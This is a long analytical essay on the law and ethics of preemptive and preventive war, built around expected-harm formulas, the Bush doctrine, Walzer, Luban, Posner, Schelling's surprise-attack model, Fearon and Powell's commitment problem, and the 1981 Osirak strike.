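The doctrine makes it much harder to judge afterwards whether an attack was justified. The White House wanted to act against weapons because enemies could hide them, so other governments would usually have to trust American intelligence. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of these weapons, but nobody could confirm this until after the invasion. Annan's panel later proposed that states with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council rather than act alone.

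### Capability treated as intent

The doctrine also made it too easy to infer that a state planned to use a weapon because it had one. The Arms Control Association observed in its summary of the strategy that the policy called the threat imminent because it assumed that hostile states and groups had already obtained these weapons and meant to use them. A government may want nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, gain prestige or extract concessions. Steinberg and colleagues noted in 2002 that North Korea, which might already have had a bomb or two for ten years, had not launched an offensive in that time.

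According to USINFO (2002), a US government news service, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz asked an audience in October 2002 who had known in August 2001 that an attack was imminent. He meant that proof of intent may arrive only with the attack. If nobody can tell a harmless programme from a dangerous one, waiting for proof puts the whole risk on the potential victims.

The September 11 attacks offer limited support for loosening the imminence standard. By August 2001 al-Qaeda had declared its hostility and bombed two American embassies, and the United States had already fired missiles at its camps in Afghanistan in 1998, citing an imminent threat of further attacks. Washington did not need to infer the group's intentions from its weapons. It lacked knowledge of the plot, which a looser legal standard would not have supplied.

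Steinberg and colleagues accept that a terrorist group's past attacks and open threats can substitute for evidence of a specific plan. A hostile state's record deserves some weight too. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own people, which made an attack more plausible. But that record did not show that Iraq had decided to attack the United States, which could retaliate far more heavily than Iraq's earlier victims.

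### Sofaer's criteria for necessary preemption

Abraham Sofaer, a former Legal Adviser to the State Department, tried to give the doctrine a more definite legal form in *On the Necessity of Pre-emption* (2003). He argued that Webster's strict formula suits a case like the Caroline, in which the country where the threat arises is not responsible for it and is able and willing to stop it. A government that is itself the source of the danger cannot claim the same protection. For such cases Sofaer proposed to judge necessity by four factors:

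- the nature and magnitude of the threat;
- the likelihood that it will materialise unless the defender acts first;
- whether alternatives to force are available, and whether the defender has exhausted them;
- whether force would be consistent with the terms and purposes of the UN Charter and other applicable agreements.

Sofaer's list improves on the strategy by separating how bad an attack would be from how likely it is. A government that relies on its enemy's capability alone has shown only how bad an attack would be. Sofaer also requires governments to exhaust alternatives, which other governments can check because talks and inspections usually leave a public record. However, Sofaer did not say how likely an attack must be, so a very grave threat might still outweigh thin evidence.

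The factor about the Charter is the hardest to apply. On a strict reading of Article 51, no first strike is consistent with the Charter, and the other three factors become irrelevant. Other readers could use this factor to ask whether the defender is supporting a decision that the Security Council has already made. If the Council had ordered the hostile state to stop work on the closing site and the state had refused, a strike would have a better claim to serve the Charter's purposes than one based on the defender's fears alone. The defender would still have to explain why it, and not the Council, should decide how to respond to the refusal.

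## The expected-harm argument for preventive war

Sofaer left open how likely an attack must be before a state may strike first. One answer is that the more harm the attack would do, the less likely it needs to be. A 2 per cent chance of losing a capital city may justify a strike when a 2 per cent chance of losing a border post would not. A government that reasons this way compares the expected harm of striking with the expected harm of holding back, and the date of the attack matters only if it changes one of those estimates.

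In *Using Force* (2004), John Yoo, a law professor who had worked in Bush's Justice Department, defends a test of this kind. He argues that the law of self-defence should give less weight to how soon an attack will come and more to its probability and the size of the harm. He thinks lawyers largely borrowed the imminence requirement from criminal law, and that it makes little sense between states. This argument has some merit, since a person who fears a neighbour can usually call the police, while a threatened state may find that the Security Council does nothing.

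The American judge Richard Posner, known for applying economics to law, takes a similar view in *Preventive War* (2004). He denies that imminence should be an absolute condition of going to war and wants governments to compare costs and benefits instead. His son Eric Posner, writing with fellow law professor Alan Sykes, models the decision formally in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005). They conclude that the law might properly let states use force against "rogue" states before a threat is imminent, though only "under certain conditions". They call this "preemptive self-defense", but it is usually called preventive force.

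The argument still has supporters. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under Bush, has applied it to Iran in an article for the Hudson Institute, writing that the imminence standard "produces paralysis in the face of increasing danger". At its *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum*, the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative lawyers, put Yoo on a panel about whether a lower threshold for force would make the world safer.

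### The premises

The traditional case for preventive war has two steps, according to the philosopher David Luban (2004), in an article also called *Preventive War*. The war protects something worth protecting, such as the state's security, and fighting now is better than fighting later. A stronger version spells out what "better" requires:

1. The feared attack would do vast harm.
2. Analysts can estimate its probability well enough to act on.
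3. Force would lower that probability.
4. If the defender waits, it will lose the chance to use force effectively.
5. Gentler means, such as inspections or deterrence, would not do as well.
6. The strike would do less harm than it can be expected to prevent.

The conclusion is that the defender may strike even though no attack is imminent. Anyone who accepts all six premises but rejects the conclusion has to explain why a government should choose the course it expects to cause more deaths.

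### A formula and an example

The defender should strike if

**(p − q) × H > C**

where:

- *p* is the probability of an attack if the defender does not strike and uses the best peaceful means it has;
- *q* is the probability of an attack if the defender strikes;
- *H* is the harm the attack would do;
- *C* is the expected harm of the strike itself, including retaliation and any war that follows.

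The left side of the formula is the expected harm that the strike prevents. Posner also considers discounting harms that are years away, as investors discount future money, but he doubts that this is appropriate for national or global harms. The formula leaves out discounting, which makes a strike easier to justify.

Invented figures for the closing site illustrate the argument. A nuclear attack on the defender's capital would kill a million people. Analysts estimate the risk of such an attack at 2 per cent if the builders finish the plant. Bombing the plant now would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent rather than zero, because the hostile state might build another elsewhere. The bombing and the retaliation would kill 6,000 people.

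If the defender holds back, the expected number of deaths is 20,000, which is 2 per cent of a million. If it strikes, the number is 11,000, made up of the 6,000 people killed by the strike and 5,000 expected deaths from the risk that the bombs do not remove. The strike therefore prevents 15,000 expected deaths and causes 6,000, which makes it the better choice under the formula. Yet there is a 98 per cent chance that the defender would be killing thousands of people to stop an attack that was never going to happen.

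Changing one figure at a time reverses the answer:

| Change | Expected deaths without a strike | Expected deaths with a strike | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 11,000 | Strike |
| The estimate is four times too high, and the risk is really 0.5% | 5,000 | 7,250 | Hold back |
| Inspections could halve the risk to 1% | 10,000 | 11,000 | Inspect |
| The strike has a 5% chance of starting a wider war that kills 200,000 more | 20,000 | 21,000 | Hold back |

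If the estimate is four times too high, the strike still removes three quarters of the risk, but the risk was much smaller to begin with. With the other figures unchanged, the strike breaks even at a risk of 0.8 per cent.

Several smaller errors can together reverse the result, just as one large error can. Suppose the risk is 1.4 per cent, the strike removes 60 per cent of it instead of 75, and the chance of the wider war is only 1.5 per cent. The strike would then prevent 8,400 expected deaths and cause 9,000.

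### Estimating the probability

In the original example, the analysts must be able to distinguish a 2 per cent risk from a 0.5 per cent risk. Weather forecasters can learn to make such fine distinctions by checking their forecasts against thousands of days, but analysts have no comparable record of hostile states building nuclear plants inside mountains. The political philosopher Michael Walzer raised this problem in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought that before governments could make such calculations, they would need to run impossible experiments, fighting some wars and forgoing others. Luban adds that hostile leaders may not know what they will want in a few years, and that once a preventive war has begun, nobody can find out whether the attack it was meant to prevent would have happened.

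Even an attack that looks imminent may not be. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Shue (2005) recalls that in October 1973 Henry Kissinger raised the alert level of American nuclear forces to warn the Soviet Union to stay out of a conflict. Moscow might have mistaken this for preparations for a nuclear attack and struck first. Shue considers a mistake "far, far more likely" in a preventive war, because the state that strikes first has even less evidence that an attack is coming.

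Posner concedes that the probability and size of a distant attack are hard to estimate, citing the weapons that were never found in Iraq, but he does not find this a compelling argument against preventive war. The best reason to agree with him is that a government that waits is also guessing. Even if it never estimates the risk, it acts as though the risk were low enough to accept.

That is true, but it doesn't make the guess any better. Posner illustrated his argument with a 50 per cent chance of an attack that would do the victim 100 units of harm, for an expected harm of 50. In *Posner forgets himself again*, Healy (2005) mocks how confidently Posner "slaps probabilities on things". Round numbers are fine in an illustration, but a government deciding whether to attack needs real estimates. A cautious supporter of the argument could allow an attack only when even the lowest credible estimate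 of the risk exceeds the break-even point. If honest analysts put the risk between 0.2 and 4 per cent, this rule would forbid bombing the closing site.

### Very large harms

In the expected-harm argument, a large enough harm can make the strength of the evidence almost irrelevant. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) quotes the Medium Lobster, a satirical blogger who applied Posner's reasoning to an attack from the moon. The probability of such an attack is tiny, but the harm would include human extinction, so the case for a preventive strike looks overwhelming.

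A supporter can answer that the probability of moonmen is so close to zero that the expected harm is negligible too. This answer works for the moon, where nobody has any evidence of an enemy, but less well for a real enemy with an unknown chance of causing an enormous catastrophe. If the attack in the example would kill 100 million people instead of one million, the strike breaks even at a risk of 0.008 per cent, or one in 12,500. No intelligence agency can distinguish that risk from one in a million, so the decision to strike would depend on how bad the government thinks the worst case could be, regardless of what its spies reported.

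Very large harms can also count against striking. A war that begins with the bombing of a nuclear plant has a small chance of becoming a catastrophe, and a government that takes other unlikely disasters seriously has to consider this one too.

### What force can achieve, and what else might work

Bombing a weapons programme does not always make an attack less likely. Steinberg points out that a state may have hidden or dispersed its facilities, or be able to rebuild them quickly. Other states may speed up their own programmes to protect themselves. The target may retaliate, and an unpopular government there may gain support. If the strike makes the target's leaders more determined to use a bomb once they have one, *q* could be higher than *p*, and the strike would increase the expected harm even without counting its own victims.

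There are also good arguments for using or threatening preventive force. Steinberg notes that nuclear weapons may embolden the state that owns them and lead its neighbours to want them too. These harms can occur without a nuclear attack, so a figure for *H* that covers only the destruction of a city leaves them out. The threat of force can also be useful without a strike. Steinberg thinks the United States' 1994 threat against North Korea's nuclear facilities may have helped bring North Korea to negotiate.

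Gentler means have a better record than the argument for prevention suggests. South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up nuclear weapons without being bombed, and Argentina and Brazil abandoned early programmes. Few of these governments were as hostile to anyone as the one at the closing site, though, and three had inherited their weapons from the Soviet Union. China is a harder case for supporters of preventive war. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking its nuclear facilities but decided against it. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war. A single case cannot prove that the risk was small, but a government using the formula at the time could easily have calculated that bombing was the better choice.

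Feith asks whether Kennedy would have been wiser to wait until the Soviet missiles in Cuba were fuelled and targeted. Waiting probably would not have been wiser. But Kennedy chose the quarantine over air strikes, so the example supports acting before an attack is imminent more strongly than it supports bombing.

War destroys people and property that neither side gets back, so both would usually do better to agree on the likely outcome without fighting. But a state about to become much stronger cannot easily convince others that it will not use its new strength. The defender faces this problem at the closing site. Inspections help because they let the defender check whether the other state is keeping its promise.

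### The value of waiting

The formula compares striking now with never striking, but a defender that can strike later can also wait and learn more. Suppose the 2 per cent estimate is an average, and the risk is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5 per cent. In a year the defender will know which, and it can still bomb the plant then. If it waits and strikes only if the risk turns out to be 3.5 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 9,875, compared with 11,000 if it strikes at once. Waiting is better, even though the formula favoured striking over doing nothing.

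The argument therefore needs the premise that the defender will lose its chance, which may be true of the closing site but is probably false of the five-year bomb. Shue adds that if a government plans to fight a war early because it expects to fight it anyway, that war might otherwise never have started.

### Whose deaths count

Posner compares the costs and benefits "to the nation" that is deciding whether to fight, which makes a strike much easier to justify. If 5,500 of the 6,000 people killed at the closing site are foreigners and the nation ignores them, its break-even risk falls from 0.8 per cent to less than 0.07 per cent. The philosopher Chris Bertram, commenting on a blog post about Posner's argument, objected that a consequentialist calculation should count everybody impartially. He is right if the calculation is meant to justify the war morally. A calculation that leaves out most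 of the dead can at best show that the war serves that nation's interests.

Yoo uses a different measure, the stability of the international system, which he suggests could be seen as a public good that the United States and its allies provide. This measure is broader than one nation's interests but even harder to quantify, and it is awkward if the country providing the stability also decides what would disrupt it.

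Counting everyone equally does not address the objection that the people a preventive strike kills have done nothing yet. In *Just Strike*, a guide for commanders, US Air Force major Huntsman draws on philosopher Seth Lazar's version of expected utility, which takes account of rights. Such a calculation could give extra weight to killing people who pose no present threat, which would raise *C* and rule out many strikes that a simple count of deaths allows.

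### Why the highest estimates are often too high

Even if a government's analysts are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate threats, the estimates that lead to war will tend to be too high. This selection effect arises because the government strikes only where the estimate is alarming, and overestimates are more alarming than accurate estimates of the same danger.

Suppose a government reviews a hundred weapons programmes over several decades. Ninety have a true risk of 0.5 per cent, and ten have a true risk of 2 per cent. In each group, the analysts estimate the risk correctly 80 per cent of the time, at four times its true level 10 per cent of the time, and at a quarter of its true level 10 per cent of the time. Each strike would kill 6,000 people and carry a 3 per cent chance of the wider war that kills 200,000 more, so its expected death toll is 12,000. The break-even risk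 is now 1.6 per cent, so an estimate of 2 per cent still justifies a strike.

The analysts will report a risk of at least 2 per cent for eighteen programmes. Nine of these have a risk of 2 per cent, and the other nine are low-risk programmes whose risk the analysts have overestimated. Across all hundred programmes, the analysts overestimate the risk of ten and underestimate the risk of ten. The eighteen that the government bombs include all ten overestimates (one of them a dangerous programme that the analysts thought was even worse) and none of the underestimates.

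Auctions produce a similar effect, which economists call the winner's curse. The company that wins the right to drill an oil field is often the one that most overestimated how much oil was there.

A government could correct for this if it knew how common dangerous programmes were. In the example, programmes estimated to carry a 2 per cent risk have an average true risk of only about 1.2 per cent, so the government should not bomb on that estimate. But real governments do not know the proportions, and they see each crisis as a special case.

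Seeking more opinions can make the problem worse if leaders listen to the most frightening one. If five agencies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of overstating a 0.5 per cent risk fourfold, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will report 2 per cent. Averaging the reports would help, but few leaders would be calm enough to do so when one of them warns of a nuclear bomb.

Supporters of prevention can fairly reply that decisions to wait have the opposite bias. The government in the example leaves eighty-two programmes alone, including all ten that it underestimated, one of which is dangerous. The two biases are not equally harmful here, though. Most hostile programmes never lead to an attack, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

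### Walzer and Luban

Some philosophers reject the full calculation but think that Webster's formula is too strict. Walzer proposed to replace imminent attack with what he called "sufficient threat". He required three things:

- a manifest intent to injure;
- active preparation that makes the intent a real danger;
- a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk.

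Boastful speeches and ordinary arms races do not meet Walzer's standard, but he thought that Israel's first strike in 1967 did. The case of the fuelled missiles probably meets it too, since the defender does not have to be certain of a launch. The five-year bomb case does not, because waiting another month changes little. The case of the closing site is difficult because waiting does increase the risk, but there is no known plan to use the weapon, and Walzer required manifest intent.

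Luban rejects a general right to wage preventive war but allows it against a "rogue state", which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a history of acting on that ideology, and a growing capacity to threaten other states. He would let only the likely victim strike. He thought Saddam Hussein's Iraq fitted the description of a rogue state but would probably have used new weapons against Iran or perhaps Israel, so his exception could have allowed those two countries to attack, but not the United States or Britain. The exception also allows war against a state that is likely to pass weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. It excludes threats to prosperity, because including them might have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, given Japan's dependence on imported raw materials.

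For such states Luban measures imminence by probability instead of time, so an attack is imminent if its probability exceeds a high threshold, say 80 per cent. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, an essay from a 2021 West Point conference, likewise separates how certain an attack is from how soon it will come. On Luban's test, the 2 per cent risk in the example does not come close to justifying a strike, however many people the attack would kill.

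Luban recognises that a government could get round the threshold by adding up small risks over many years. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent each year, the chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − 0.9^N, which passes 80 per cent after a little more than fifteen years. Even an annual risk of 2 per cent would pass that level in about eighty. Luban replies that a yearly risk of 10 per cent suggests an enemy that does not currently intend to attack. The cumulative figure mostly reflects the chance that the enemy will change its mind or that an accident will start a war. He therefore requires evidence of the enemy's record, policy and intentions. Proof that Saddam Hussein planned to give nuclear weapons to terrorists would have been enough, but a fear that his successors might do so one day would not.

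The exception depends on identifying rogue states correctly, and Luban's main example, Nazi Germany, shows how hard that is. He thinks Hitler's ideology and conduct should have made his intentions obvious by the mid-1930s, but notes that in 1937 Winston Churchill still thought Hitler might turn out to be one of the great figures of history. The economist John Quiggin, in *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), doubts that what was known in 1936 could have justified a war over Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland, and thinks an invasion might well have failed.

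Shue reads Luban as largely defending Bush's policy. Shue knew of no evidence that the governments of Iraq, Iran or North Korea were unconditionally committed to attacking the United States. He would allow more room for force against terrorists who will attack no matter what anyone does. If he is right about governments, Luban's exception covers very few of them, and officials who often use it are probably misusing it.

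### Why someone who accepts the arithmetic may still want a rule

Rule-consequentialism judges general rules by their results, whereas act-consequentialism judges each act by its own. A rule-consequentialist can think that only consequences matter and still not want governments to calculate them before each war. Quiggin grants that perfectly rational leaders would do best to decide case by case. But real leaders tend to think foreigners are more malicious and less rational than they really are, and to be overconfident in their own plans. Both biases favour war, so he thinks the case for following a rule is particularly strong in decisions about war. He writes of "pre-emptive" war, but he is answering Posner's case for preventive war.

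Of the hundred weapons programmes in the example, a government with perfect information would bomb only the ten dangerous ones and prevent a net 30,000 expected deaths. The government with imperfect analysts bombs eighteen, which causes about 47,000 more expected deaths than bombing none. A rule against preventive strikes does much better than this government's own judgement, though worse than perfect information would allow. Different figures could change this result. If there were no chance of a wider war, for example, the imperfect government would save lives on balance. The case for a rule therefore depends on how often governments misjudge these risks, as they did in Iraq.

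Eve Garrard, one of Quiggin's readers, objected that leaders are just as likely to be overconfident when they decide not to fight, and mentioned Rwanda and Darfur. That is a fair warning against assuming that inaction is safe, but in both places the killing had already begun, so a government did not need to forecast an attack years ahead. Another reader complained that the rule would forbid a preventive war even if it really were the best choice, and that the rule's supporters would call that a success. Supporters should admit that this is a drawback, but they can accept it because leaders who are wrong about such a case will usually feel as sure as leaders who are right.

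The arithmetic also helps to explain why the rule might allow force against an imminent attack. Suppose the estimated risk from the fuelled missiles is 80 per cent and the other figures are the same as at the closing site. If the estimate is four times too high, the true risk is still 20 per cent, and a strike that removes three quarters of it prevents 150,000 expected deaths. The error that reversed the answer at the closing site therefore doesn't change it here. A distant attack with an 80 per cent probability would leave the same margin for error, which Luban's test takes into account, but other governments would find the estimate much harder to check.

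Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Preventive War, What Is It Good For?*, shows that not all consequentialists support an absolute ban on preventive war. He condemns the invasion of Iraq and thinks Bush's policy was too broad, but argues that some exceptional preventive wars could be justified. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, also allows some preventive wars and treats knowledge as the main difficulty.

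One compromise is to keep the rule unless the case for breaking it is very strong. This would let a government act on evidence such as a recording of hostile leaders agreeing to destroy its capital. It offers less protection against mistaken wars when the case rests on an estimate, because the governments with the apparently strongest cases will include many whose analysts have overestimated the threat, and they will have no obvious way of knowing it.

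## What happens when every state may strike early

A government that weighs the expected harm of a single strike treats the probability that its enemy will attack as fixed. In a crisis that probability can change, because the enemy may strike early if it thinks the government is about to. A legal standard that lets one state act sooner also lets its rivals act sooner. Political scientists have described two ways this can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Each state may attack because it fears a surprise attack by the other, or a declining state may fight now because its rival cannot credibly promise to show restraint after growing stronger.

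### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed surprise attack in a 1958 RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, and later in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). In the book, he imagines taking a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot. Either man may then shoot first because he expects the other to shoot in self-defence.

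Schelling values peace at 1 for each side, attacking an unprepared rival at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being caught unprepared at −0.5. Since peace is best for both, neither has any reason to attack a rival it trusts not to attack. But a rival might attack anyway, through irrationality, by mistake or because it secretly prefers war. Once the chance of this passes 50 per cent, attacking becomes the better choice. At 20 per cent, holding back is worth 0.7 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) and attacking is worth 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5). At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2.

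In Schelling's model, small fears do not grow past that point by feeding on each other, provided both sides are rational and know the chances. When each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, each can see that the other has no good reason to attack on purpose, so the fear goes no further. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too. A large basic danger can therefore start a war without fear of the other side's fear, which adds nothing when the danger is small. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) notes that the political scientist Robert Powell also denies that rational adversaries can get into such a spiral.

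Schelling does get a spiral when he adds nervousness. A frightened man is more likely to shoot, which frightens his opponent, and as each man's fear feeds the other's, shooting becomes more likely. Governments can behave in a similar way without anyone losing their nerve, because they depend on warning systems that make mistakes. An operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or a bomber for a seagull. With a given budget, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will therefore tolerate more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to adjust its own system in the same way.

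Schelling concludes that a state can benefit from being less able to surprise its enemy, and may even gain by paying for the enemy's warning system. He compares the two states to business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

### The commitment problem

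Because war is destructive, both sides would usually do better with a peaceful division of the stakes. Fearon argues that a rising state cannot secure one simply by promising a declining state generous terms. Both sides can foresee that the rising state will have good reason to demand more once it is stronger, and that no authority above states can hold it to its word.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a simple condition for war from a model in which two states divide a territory that yields benefits every year. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, but the fighting permanently destroys part of its value. If the states care about future years almost as much as the present one, the declining state will attack when

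**Δ × (1 − d) > d**

where Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning a war, and *d* is the share of the territory's value that war destroys.

Suppose the territory yields 100 a year, war would destroy 20 per cent of that, and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise from 30 to 70 per cent. The left side of the condition is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, which is more than 0.2, so the declining state attacks. It reasons as follows:

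1. If it fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a territory worth 80 a year, so it can expect 56 a year on average.
2. If it waits, the rival will be the one that can expect 56 from a war, and will accept nothing less in peacetime. That leaves the declining state with 44.
3. The rival can offer it the entire 100 this year, but one good year does not make up for losing 12 in every later year.

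Both states would be better off with a permanent split of 60 to 40. The declining state would get 60 instead of 56, and the rival would get 40 instead of the 24 it can expect from fighting now. But the rival would abandon the split as soon as it could get 56. A smaller shift in power, or a more destructive war, removes the reason to attack:

| Rival's chance of winning rises from 30% to | Share destroyed by war | Declining state's yearly income if it fights now | Yearly income later if it waits | Better choice |
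|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 56 | 44 | Fight |
| 50% | 20% | 56 | 60 | Wait |
| 70% | 30% | 49 | 51 | Wait |

The result also depends on patience. In the top row, the declining state fights only if it values next year's income at more than about 79 per cent of this year's. A leader who expects to lose office soon might prefer to take the 100 and leave the problem to a successor.

In Fearon's earlier model, the cost of war is a fixed sum. That sum is trivial next to an endless stream of future income, so very patient states would fight over almost any decline in their power. Powell's assumption that war permanently destroys a share of the income seems more realistic, and under it only large and rapid shifts in power lead to war.

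In both models the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not a later attack. Fearon applies this to 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary, which had restless Slavic populations. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. That refusal may have helped bring on a war that neither side wanted.

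Fearon does not think preventive motives alone caused the First World War. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down. Fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to take the risk.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage creates the same kind of problem. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. If war destroys 20 per cent of the stakes, states cannot sustain peace once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does. Fearon doubts that real states reach this point. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of attacking, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer.

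A rising state can sometimes avert a preventive attack by limiting its own growth. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. In the closing-site example, the hostile state could stop digging before the plant is too deep to bomb. This would be more convincing than a promise never to use a weapon, because the defender could still strike if the digging resumed.

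### What an imminence rule can change

An imminence rule can reduce reciprocal fear if states expect each other to follow it. A state that is not preparing an attack then has less reason to expect one from its rivals, and they have less reason to fear that it will panic and strike first. In Schelling's example, the reduction in fear matters most near the 50 per cent threshold. A doctrine that raised each side's estimate of the danger from 40 to 60 per cent would start a war, while a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would change neither side's decision. Like a stricter setting on a warning system, requiring strong evidence of an attack also produces fewer false alarms but increases the risk of missing a real attack.

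The rule is much less useful in the last hours of a crisis. Suppose both neighbours in the missile case have fuelled their missiles as a precaution. Each can see the other's preparations and argue in good faith that an attack is imminent. On the wider reading of the UN Charter, both may then have a lawful reason to strike. The strict reading would forbid both strikes, but a frightened government might not obey it. Missiles that can survive a surprise attack would probably help more at this stage than either reading, because their owner can wait and still strike back if attacked.

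The commitment problem is harder for law to solve. A rule that protects against attack does little to reassure a declining state that fears future peace terms. The Charter forbids the state's rival to threaten force, but a much stronger rival rarely has to make the threat explicit. Powell also points out that a state may attack because guarding against a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it, and an imminence rule does nothing to reduce that cost.

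Law can still make preventive war more expensive through sanctions, lost trade and lost allies. In the example of the territory worth 100 a year, a penalty on the declining state alone would have to exceed 12 a year to make waiting the better choice. If the rising rival would face the same penalty for attacking later, the penalty only has to exceed 6. At exactly 6, the declining state can expect 50 from fighting now. The rival can also expect only 50 from fighting later, so it can demand no more than 50 in peacetime, which leaves the declining state with as much as it would get by fighting. A general ban on aggression is therefore more effective than a penalty aimed at one country, because it also limits what the rising state can extract.

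All this assumes that somebody imposes the penalty. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and fear, doubt that anyone will. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, writes that states will not obey an unenforced law if their existence is threatened. He argues that there would be fewer wars and arms races if the Charter had much influence. On this view, a government decides whether to strike based on how frightened it is, and its lawyers justify the decision afterwards.

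The realist reply is convincing for a state that truly believes its survival is at stake. It is less able to explain the many cases in which a state had reason to strike but held back. In the late 1940s, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union would probably get them too. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, says that the United States probably did not exploit this monopoly mainly because of a strong moral aversion to starting wars. A realist can answer that war with the Soviet Union would have been ruinous in any case, which is enough to prevent war in Powell's model. Both explanations may be true, and one case is not enough to show how much each mattered.

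### How often states strike first

According to the Carnegie Council, a 1995 study by the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars in about a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Two of the three are debatable, because Germany had strong preventive motives in 1914 and Egypt may not have been about to attack in 1967.

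Reiter's count suggests that the reciprocal fear of surprise attack seldom starts a war by itself. It is weaker evidence that the fear is harmless, because leaders who understand the danger may back away from a crisis before it leads to war, and a list of wars omits those crises. Even if such wars are rare, one between nuclear states could be catastrophic.

Estimates of how many wars were preventive depend on how researchers identify them. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Lindley used databases covering the 79 interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 with more than a thousand battle casualties. His best estimate is that about 23 of them (29 per cent) were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent. He puts the share at 15 to 18 per cent before 1900 and 30 to 39 per cent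 after 1945.

Lindley's data do not record how close the feared attack was, so he cannot separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. He mainly looks for wars in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, which is a rough test. A state can want more territory and also fear decline, as Germany did in 1914, and Lindley's method may then count its war as an ordinary war of conquest. A contented state may also attack for reasons other than fear. In his data, states in the preemptive or preventive group had, on average, less than half the power of those they attacked, which suggests that many were desperate.

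The broader theory that wars are more likely when attacking is easier than defending also has "decidedly mixed" support overall from European history, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013). In the theory's favour, the paper finds that the great powers have not fought each other since nuclear weapons made conquest so dangerous, and that neighbouring states fight much more often than distant ones.

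For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Attacks were also more likely between states with a history of violent conflict. Another team reran that analysis with the original data in 2020 and got the same estimate.

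These results support the realists, with some reservations. Fuhrmann and Kreps explain on the political science site Good Authority that their cases include wartime raids, such as Allied attacks on German facilities in the Second World War. A state already at war is not deciding whether to break the peace, so its behaviour is weak evidence about an imminence rule. In addition, almost any peacetime strike on a nuclear plant would bring condemnation, and with so little variation it is hard to detect statistically whether condemnation matters.

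Actual strikes are also uncommon. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. States have often considered such attacks but rarely carried them out, according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. Law may be part of the reason, but so may the difficulty of destroying a programme from the air.

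### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. It said it had attacked before the reactor was running because bombing it later might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel had tried to delay the project through diplomatic pressure while its air force prepared the attack, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid.

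On 19 June, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487, calling it a "clear violation" of the Charter. When explaining its vote, the United States faulted Israel for not exhausting peaceful means. It also took a broader legal position, which Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) quotes in analyzing the American case for attacking Iran. The United States held that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify defensive force.

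The two American arguments differ on whether a later strike could have been lawful. If Israel's only mistake was to give up on diplomacy too soon, a strike might have been lawful once talks had failed. If force requires evidence of a planned attack, the failure of talks would not have made it lawful. A future government seeking to justify a strike could cite the explanation of the vote, while its critics could cite the broader position.

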